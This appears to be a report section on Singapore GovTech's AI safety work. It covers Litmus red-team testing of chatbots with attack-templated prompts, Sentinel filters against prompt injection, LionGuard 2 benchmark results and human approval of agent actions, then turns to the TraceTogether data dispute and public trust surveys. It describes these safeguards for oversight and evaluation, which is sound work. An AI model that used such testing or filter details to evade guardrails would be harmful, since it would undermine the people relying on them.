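GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) sets out six principles for the agency's work: safety, fairness, robustness, security and privacy, explainability, and transparency. Robustness means that a system performs reliably. Explainability means that people can understand a decision that affects them. Transparency means that others can trace how the system was designed and how it behaves.

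Accountability is not one of the six, though GovTech mentions it elsewhere in the article. The article also includes a firm commitment to human oversight of "all AI-assisted decisions affecting citizens". Much depends on what counts as a decision. If an officer uses AI to assess an application for aid, the commitment clearly applies. If a chatbot tells a resident he doesn't qualify, it has made no official decision, but he may still give up.

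GovTech's testing service, Litmus, sends an application hostile or awkward requests and checks the responses. Developers can include these tests in their automated process for releasing each new version. The testing method comes from a pilot that GovTech staff ran on two chatbots before their public release.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tested whole applications because a chatbot consists of a language model plus instructions, documents and filters, and any of these can make it more or less safe. They treated the chatbot as a closed box and looked only at what went in and what came out, as a user would.

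They first chose three groups of risks: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. They worried about bad legal, medical or financial advice partly because people see a government chatbot as an authority. They then wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used templates for common attacks to make 21 harder versions of each, or 33,600 in total. They used another language model to check whether the chatbot had refused. The safety score is the share of prompts that received a safe response.

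Goh and colleagues reported that the tests exposed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before launch. Their account of the pilot gives no scores for the two chatbots, so readers can't tell how serious the problems were. They caution that a perfect score does not prove there is no risk, and that each organisation has to choose its own pass mark.

They also warn that the scores do not measure usefulness. In the aid example, a chatbot could refuse every hostile request and still use the wrong income limit. Finding that error takes a separate accuracy test, with questions about aid and answers that someone has checked against the rules. In its May 2026 reply, MDDI said that tools for officers undergo safety and accuracy testing, but did not publish the results.

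### Sentinel and the LionGuard filter

Sentinel is GovTech's guardrail service. A developer connects an application to it, chooses filters and sets the confidence level at which a filter flags text. The filters cover toxic language, personal data, hallucinations and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make an AI system behave in unintended ways. A stricter setting blocks more harmful text but also more harmless questions.

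It is unclear how widely agencies use the two services. GovTech's product pages, *Litmus* and *Sentinel*, label both a "proof of concept". But Shaun Khoo, the technical lead of GovTech's responsible AI team, wrote in April 2026 that they served the entire public sector. That month GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, said the government's AI platform supplied commercial language models with Sentinel already built in, as reported in GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. Developers who use the platform therefore get the filters without asking for them.

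Public evidence is much better for one of the filters, LionGuard 2. Filters made abroad often miss abuse in Singlish, which mixes English with words from Chinese, Malay and other languages. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small filter built for local speech. An existing OpenAI model turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a much smaller program uses these to judge whether the text is unsafe. The team trained that program on 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean online forums, and can retrain it in under two minutes.

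They compared it with six other companies' filters and their own earlier version on 17 sets of test data. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The highest possible score is 100. These were some of the results on RabakBench, a set of tests for Singapore:

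| Filter | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| Amazon | 69.6 | not supported |
| OpenAI | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| Google | 62.5 | 73.4 |

The Singlish result is impressive for such a small program, and local data seems to explain most of it. When the team trained the same design only on public English data, it scored an average of 45.3, compared with 80.3 when they used only Singaporean comments. The filter is weaker in Tamil, one of Singapore's four official languages, which is a problem of fairness as well as accuracy because Tamil speakers get less protection.

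The comparison also somewhat favours LionGuard, because RabakBench uses the same harm categories as the filter, while the rival products were built around other lists. Results were more mixed on four general English tests. LionGuard 2 came first on two, but both contain only unsafe prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100. The study measures whether a filter recognises harmful language, and a filter that does so could still let through a polite answer that gives a resident the wrong income limit.

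### Trials of AI agents

AI agents make mistakes harder to contain because they can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent could fill in and submit a resident's application before anyone noticed an error. In November 2025, MDDI (2025) told Parliament that the government was taking "a careful approach" because the risks could have "cascading consequences".

In August 2025, GovTech, two other Singapore agencies and Google began about four months of tests with AI agents that operate a computer as a person would. They reported the results in *AI Agents* (2026), published by the Cyber Security Agency.

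In the first trial, an agent checked government websites and found faults that the testers had planted, such as inactive pages and filler text. In the second, agents tested the safety of chatbots in several languages, which saved a lot of manual work but was "not entirely error free". In the third, which is closest to the aid example, an agent guided applicants or social workers through requests for social assistance. The agencies concluded that it could reduce the need for helplines and follow-up on incomplete forms. Their summary gives no error rates, and Google, which helped run the trials, sells this technology.

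The agencies recommended that a person approve riskier actions before an agent takes them. For less risky actions, a later review could be enough, as long as someone could reverse the action and the person affected had a way to put things right. By that standard, an agent might save a draft application on its own but should probably stop before submitting it.

Singapore released a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI (2026) told Parliament that, under the framework, organisations should not let an agent take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should tell people when they are dealing with an agent. Asked what would make the framework enforceable in high-risk sectors, the ministry did not say what would, but promised to keep monitoring how organisations use agents.

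### A registry for officers' agents

In June 2026 GovTech was developing a registry of AI agents for all 150,000 public officers. The registry would track who owns each agent and what it does, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). The registry is part of AI Assistant Desk, a set of tools meant to give every officer a secure digital assistant. Some officers were already testing it, and GovTech planned a wider release later in the year.

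The registry mainly supports accountability. If an agent sends the wrong letter to a thousand people, GovTech should be able to find out whose agent it was and what else it did. AI Assistant Desk would add guardrails on actions, which could stop agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government, or limit how many people they can write to. These controls should be more dependable than a filter on language, because a computer can determine exactly whether an agent is trying to delete a file. But they don't check the content of a letter an agent is allowed to send.

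The government was still working on the rules in late 2026. In October, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said the government was strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous systems, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). On 4 November, another senior minister of state, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that it was developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

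## Public trust: TraceTogether and the satisfaction surveys

Citizens can't inspect the tests and filters inside a government AI system, so they largely have to take the government's word that it is safe. Trust here means believing that the government will keep its word, especially about people's data. High satisfaction and wide use don't prove that people have this trust. Satisfaction is what people think of a service they have tried, and use depends on whether they need the service and have an alternative.

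Someone can think the government's tax website is excellent and still suspect that other agencies see their figures. Many Singaporeans noticed this difference between liking a service and trusting the government with their data in January 2021, because of TraceTogether, the COVID-19 contact-tracing system that GovTech built under Kok. TraceTogether was the main test in those years of public trust in something GovTech had made, although it was not an AI system.

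### How TraceTogether worked

GovTech launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020. A phone running it used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to detect other users' phones nearby, and kept a record of these encounters. If a user caught COVID-19, contact tracers could use the record to find people who had been close by. The government gave older people and others without smartphones small Bluetooth tokens that did the same job. A separate system, SafeEntry, recorded where people went by requiring visitors to public venues to check in with details such as an identity or phone number.

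The token had no GPS or mobile connection, and the government let independent experts take one apart to check. Several outside reviewers called the app one of the "least intrusive" of its kind in Southeast Asia, according to Singapore Policy Journal's *In TraceTogether We Trust*.

The assurances about the data came from ministers and official releases. In 2020, Vivian Balakrishnan, then the minister in charge of Smart Nation, said the data was solely for contact tracing (Siew, 2021, *TraceTogether debacle shows Singapore needs better data protection*). A government release also promised that the tokens would be used only to fight the pandemic. Basu, in *How GovTech shaped Singapore’s Covid-19 response*, quotes the release and reports a speech by Janil Puthucheary, who counted public trust among the greatest challenges and warned that one breach could set the whole effort back. He was talking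 about security, but the trouble that later arose did not involve a security breach.

### The police and the data

On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, minister of state for home affairs, said the police could obtain "any data, including TraceTogether data, for criminal investigations". The power came from the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets the police demand whatever they consider "necessary or desirable" for a case, no matter who holds it. The code was older than TraceTogether, so the promise had been wrong from the start. Police had already used the data in a murder investigation.

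The next day Balakrishnan admitted that he had not thought of these powers. He argued that the police might need the data to investigate crimes such as terrorism or murder, and said he was open to changing the law. In February he apologised in Parliament and said the link to the code had not "crossed the minds" of himself or his engineers.

Parliament then passed a law that limited use of the data to contact tracing and investigations of serious crimes. The law restricted the police more than before, but it didn't restore the original promise, which had no exception for serious crime. In a March interview with the BBC, Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong said the government had "made a mistake" in not telling people at the outset that the police could use the data.

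Kok seems to have said nothing in public about the dispute. He didn't make the promises that are on record, and he had no say over criminal law. But the engineers Balakrishnan mentioned were presumably from GovTech. If Balakrishnan's account is right, Kok's agency released a system holding sensitive records without checking whether the ministers' promises were consistent with the law. An agency of engineers would normally leave that check to lawyers and policy officials, and there is no public evidence of whether Kok knew about the police power.

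### Rules before launch and an outside check

Few of the critics thought the police should never see such data. Siew accepted that the police needed the right tools for serious crimes. Teo Yi-Ling and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a think tank and graduate school at Nanyang Technological University, worried less about police access than about how easily the government had lifted its own limits.

The Singapore Policy Journal article pointed out that GovTech's mandatory standards for digital services covered ease of use, accessibility and consistency, but gave teams little guidance on privacy or accountability. Kok's practice of asking citizens what they wanted was unlikely to fill that gap, since few of them would have brought up the Criminal Procedure Code. The article proposed writing principles in plain language, using a checklist for each project and naming people responsible for a product's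 effects on society. A checklist question about which laws let other agencies demand the data might have prevented the controversy with a few hours of legal work.

Siew wanted stricter legal requirements for access to contact-tracing data. Singapore's requirements already varied by type of record. A police sergeant could ask for ordinary documents, but only an inspector or a more senior officer could ask a bank for customer information. Siew suggested that a public prosecutor might have to make the case for access to contact-tracing data.

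The critics also wanted independent oversight of the government. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act binds businesses but not the government, which Teo and Harjani called the country's most significant user of data. They proposed an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints and bad practice) for the ethical use of technology, with audits open to the public. Siew suggested an independent ombudsman for data protection in the public sector.

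The government answered that it had made an honest oversight, that serious crimes justified an exception, and that the law now set the limits. Teo and Harjani wrote that some citizens found the oversight hard to believe, given how many agencies had worked on the pandemic response. They credited the government with a sound data strategy in 2018 and a data security review in 2019, but thought it was still unclear who was accountable for how agencies used data.

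The critics were right that the new law was narrow, since it dealt with TraceTogether and left the rules for other government data unchanged. Of their two remedies, the checklist was more likely to stop ministers from making a false promise, while an ombudsman would be most useful after a promise had been broken. Both are relevant to AI because an agency can easily reuse records from one service to train or run a system for another.

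### Use, trust and the dispute

By early January 2021 more than 4.2 million people, over 80% of the population, were using TraceTogether. The government had announced in October 2020 that it would combine the app with SafeEntry, which would in effect make it compulsory. Some people probably signed up because they believed the promise, and others because they would soon need the app to get into a shopping centre, but the total doesn't show how many were in each group.

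General trust in the government doesn't seem to have suffered for long. *More than a Feeling* (ETHOS, 2025) reports that it rose from 70% in 2019 to 76% in 2022 and 77% in 2024. None of these figures comes from early 2021, when the anger was fresh. People's trust in the government as a whole also reflects its handling of the pandemic, which many admired. Someone could be grateful for that and still doubt the next promise about data. To measure that effect, a survey would have needed to ask people before and after January 2021 whether they believed such promises, and no published survey seems to have done so.

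### The annual satisfaction surveys

GovTech and the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office ran a yearly survey of citizens and another of businesses. In recent rounds, interviewers spoke to about 1,500 citizens face to face and telephoned 1,250 to 1,400 companies. The headline figure is the share who chose 5 or 6 on a six-point scale, meaning they were very or extremely satisfied with the government's digital services.

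| Year | Citizens | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 73% | 64% |
| 2018 | 78% | 69% |
| 2019 | 86% | 77% |
| 2020 | 85% | 76% |
| 2022 | 84% | 79% |
| 2023 | 83% | 83% |

The 2016 and 2022 figures are from MDDI's *Summary of key announcements at Committee of Supply 2023* (2023), and the 2023 figures are from a GovTech presentation by Kok's successor, Goh Wei Boon.

The 73% starting point is a little uncertain. GovTech's *Annual Digital Government Perception Survey (Citizen) Conducted in 2016*, which covered the year to March 2016, reported that 77% of people who had used online services gave a 5 or 6 for overall quality. The 73% may come from a different year or question. The cut-off also makes a large difference. When GovTech also counted ratings of 4 in the 2016 survey, the share of satisfied users rose to 95%.

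Citizen satisfaction rose most between 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic and early in Kok's time at GovTech. It then fell by about three points over four years. With 1,500 respondents, the margin of error is roughly two points either way, so the small changes from one survey to the next may be sampling error. Business satisfaction started lower but had caught up by 2023.

Commenting on the survey results in GovTech's *More Citizens and Businesses Satisfied with Government Digital Services* (2019), Kok said there was "still room for improvement". A year later, in GovTech's *More users pleased with user friendly government digital services, says poll* (2020), he spoke of good progress in making services "more user-centric" and of a bigger push to "humanise them".

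Interviewers questioned citizens for GovTech's *Annual Digital Government Perception Survey (Citizen) Conducted in 2020* between December 2020 and February 2021, a period that overlapped with the TraceTogether dispute. Satisfaction barely changed. 97% of citizens said the government had delivered its COVID-19 digital tools in time, and 98% agreed that the tools had played a key part in fighting the disease. In June 2021, Kok said GovTech was "heartened" by the results, which he called "an affirmation of the Government's commitment to invest heavily in ICT". He promised to keep improving the security of GovTech's platforms but didn't mention the police or the broken promise.

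Kok had good reason to be pleased with the surveys, and he didn't claim that they measured trust. But people could find TraceTogether timely and useful and still feel misled about its data, and none of the questions in the published results would have shown this.

The surveys reveal even less about trust in AI. GovTech says they are meant to measure satisfaction with key digital services and find areas to improve. The published figures don't separate services that use AI from those that don't, and users often can't tell which do. A resident may well give a chatbot a 6 for a quick, polite answer that is wrong. The figures are also getting old, since in July 2026 GovTech's *Our KPIs* page still presented the 2023 survey, for which interviews ended in February 2024.

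### What residents think of government AI

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to give a clear Singapore figure for trust in the government's own use of AI. Several measure something similar, but not the same thing.

Some surveys measure willingness to use AI. In research by Salesforce, a software company that sells AI agents, 98% of Singapore respondents were ready to use AI agents to deal with the government, according to Tech Edition's *AI agents can transform public service in Singapore, Salesforce research reveals* (2025). Being ready to try an agent doesn't mean trusting it with a benefits claim.

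Other surveys measure trust in the government as a regulator of AI, and their results vary widely. ISCA, the professional body for Singapore's accountants, reports that 81% of respondents in Singapore trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 54% worldwide, though 58% felt anxious about AI. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Forrester, only 41% named the national government among the institutions they trusted to manage AI's risks, CMOtech Asia reported. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap, because judging the government on its own is different from naming it among other institutions. Neither figure shows whether people trust the government to control the AI it runs.

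According to RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), residents trusted the national government, local academics and the Singapore military to oversee AI, but had little confidence in the United States, China or international organisations. The results appear to come from an online survey of 1,014 adults that RSIS carried out in May 2024 and also used in *Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in SG* (2026).

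More recent data come from the polling firm Blackbox Research, which surveyed a representative sample of 1,533 citizens and permanent residents in July 2026. In its *SensingSG Q2 2026 Special Report* (2026), 63% said AI tools had improved their lives over the past year, and 64% trusted the government to support workers through the change. Digital government services received a rating of 86% in the same poll, according to the *SensingSG Q2 2026 Briefing* (2026), but Blackbox published nothing on the use of AI in those services.

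The best recent survey on government AI is by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which questioned 48,500 people online in 44 countries, including Singapore. *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity* (Carrasco, Littig and colleagues, 2026) gives most results only globally or by region. BCG advises governments on AI projects, and it surveyed only regular internet users.

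In Asia-Pacific, about two-thirds of respondents were comfortable with AI agents handling at least simple public services, and most preferred a mix of AI and humans. Worldwide, 66% were comfortable with AI that provides information and access to services around the clock. Only 52% were comfortable with AI that decides by itself who gets a public service, and 41% were uncomfortable with it.

Carrasco and colleagues also asked people what would make them trust government AI more, and let them choose two answers from a list. About a third chose an appeal with human review, and similar shares chose public performance reports and regular independent audits. Detailed technical documentation came last, with 23%. People seem to want much the same things TraceTogether's critics asked for in 2021, although nobody has published the Singapore answers separately.
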